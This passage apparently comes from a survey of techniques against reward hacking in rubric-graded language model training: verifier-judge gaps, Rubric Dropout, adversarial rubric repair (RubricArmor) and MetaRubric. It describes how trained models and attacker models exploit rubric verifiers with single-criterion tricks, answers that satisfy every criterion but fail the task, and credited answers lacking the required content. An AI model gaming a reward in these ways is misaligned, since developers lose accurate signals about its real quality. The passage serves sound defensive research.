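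Across the four main training runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at .91 to .97. Two measures that both rise for most of a run will correlate highly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is a better test. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. In tests with models of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percent in panel score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping when the training reward was highest. The gap was an accurate signal, but by this measure both stopping rules lost little.

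The panel used the same rubrics, so the gap can reveal a mistaken verifier but not an incomplete rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of the medical run, so a developer following it would have continued training. But when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model this run produced. The method requires 3,000 extra answers per checkpoint, each scored twice by the model itself.

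### Omitting criteria at random

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step but always keeps at least three. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same criteria, because otherwise an answer could outscore the others just by being given easier criteria.

Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being omitted, both leads average 2 points, but the first is either 4 or 0, while the second is between 1 and 3 points seven times out of eight. Random omission therefore makes the reward for a one-criterion trick less steady than the reward for a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

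To test the method, they again compared scores from the training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap below is the GPT-4o-mini score minus the Claude score. The late scores and gaps are averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria omitted | Medicine: Claude's peak score | Medicine: late score | Medicine: gap | Science: Claude's peak score | Science: late score | Science: gap |
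|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline, most clearly in science, but did not stop it. Training on the full science rubrics and stopping at the peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the best late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer cannot tell when to stop training. In medicine, omitting about 60 percent of the criteria gave a lower late score than omitting none.

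Many rubrics also contain overlapping criteria. One rubric on nursemaid's elbow, an arm injury in small children, has three criteria about the injury becoming rare after about age five. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of being omitted, all three are omitted only one time in eight, and otherwise the same content still earns credit. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and omits them together. It raised the late score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

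Nearly every result comes from a single training run, and the one exception shows that single runs can be unreliable. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, omitting half the criteria appeared to raise the late score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. Block Dropout looked better than ordinary dropout in the later pair of runs and worse in the earlier pair. The science results are more convincing because dropout helped at all three model sizes.

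Claude comes from a different company than the verifier, and the test rubrics were not the ones used in training. But success still meant a higher rubric score, and omitting criteria cannot add one that the rubric's author forgot. The method costs almost nothing because the verifier grades the whole rubric in one call anyway. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but a developer needs it only to measure the effect.

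### Attacking the rubric before training

ETS once invited writers to fool e-rater. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a similar task in *Rubric Armor*. Before training begins, their method, RubricArmor, searches for answers that exploit a rubric, whereas criteria added during training can address only what the model has already done.

An attacker model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task. For a question about the capital of France, it might name Paris but place it in Asia. The verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and a judge that cannot see the rubric checks that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the criteria. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid requirements are still there. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row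 produce no accepted change.

The researchers first tested whether the rubrics could pick the better of two answers. Across nine sets of pairs, rubrics written in one attempt did so 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for those from the *Chasing the Tail* method and 77.1 percent for RubricArmor's. Four of the sets come from JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one, so these results do not depend on another rubric or a model's preferences. RubricArmor beat the single-attempt rubrics on all four by 3 to 13 points, though *Chasing the Tail* did slightly better than RubricArmor on reasoning.

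Writing out deliberately bad answers was essential. Accuracy was 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible defects and 72.8 percent when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

The evidence from training is less direct. The researchers trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real user questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as verifier and the larger GPT-4.1 as judge. RubricArmor did best on 13 of 15 measures. On a test that adjusts for answer length, it raised the smallest model's win rate from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, while *Chasing the Tail* reached 22.8 percent. It raised the strongest model's win rate only from 40.0 to 42.4 percent. The researchers did not track whether a gap grew between the verifier and a stronger judge, and they call their evidence about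 reward hacking indirect.

The method repairs incomplete or vague rubrics. It also helped weaker verifiers choose between answers, perhaps because the revised criteria state the facts needed to apply them. Repairing the rubric for each question takes several rounds of calls to a language model, but this only has to be done once. The same model serves as attacker, judge and repairer, so a defect it cannot recognize will probably remain in the rubric.

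### Credit only for what the answer contains

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tried to correct both faults. They first tested the verifier with altered answers, much as scoring engines had been tested. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 credited answers to remove everything a particular criterion required, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82 percent of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70 percent. When the edits removed general remarks instead, the two verifiers kept 93 and 95 percent of their credits. Removing the required content therefore cost more credits than removing general remarks, but usually did not change the decision.

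Their remedy, MetaRubric, has the verifier give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. The credit is the lowest of the three. An answer with scores of .9, 0 and .8 gets nothing. The rubric part of the reward is then

reward = (weighted score or overall support, whichever is lower) × (1 + quality) / 2.

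Overall support measures how well evidence backs the answer's claims, including claims the rubric doesn't cover. Quality is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. With a weighted score of .8, support of .6 and quality of .5, the reward is .6 × .75, or .45. Padding and unsupported claims can therefore lower the reward even when no criterion mentions them.

For open-ended tasks, a small separate model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the response, to check whether the response contains the facts. Training pauses at intervals to give more weight to the kinds of criteria the model being trained often fails and to consider rewording one unclear criterion. The new wording must improve agreement with reference judgments on 20 other cases without changing the original requirement.

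Fan and Yoon tested the method partly on PubMedQA, whose 500 test questions about medical research each have the correct answer yes, no or maybe. The table gives the percentage of these questions each model answered correctly.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 44.2 | 48.0 |
| Standard method with a fixed rubric | 72.4 | 70.0 | 51.6 |
| Best of three other training algorithms | 76.6 | 76.6 | 70.8 |
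| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 76.8 | 72.0 |

This is the clearest test that scores a trained model without a rubric, because each answer is checked against a label. But the lead over the best alternative is small, only one question in 500 for Qwen3-8B. The training rubrics for this task also contained the correct label, which made the verifier's task unusually easy. On difficult HealthBench conversations, graded by GPT-5.5, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 for accuracy with MetaRubric, compared with 10.6 with the standard method and 13.3 with one of the other algorithms. Each result comes from a single run.

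The changes during training seem to matter more than the finished rubric. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh Qwen3-4B on the final rubric alone, it scored 9.0 on the same HealthBench test, below the 10.6 from the standard method. Criteria and weights suited to a model's last remaining errors may be a poor guide for a model that still makes basic errors. A developer therefore needs the extra scores, the reader model and the revisions in every training run, whereas the result of RubricArmor can be reused.
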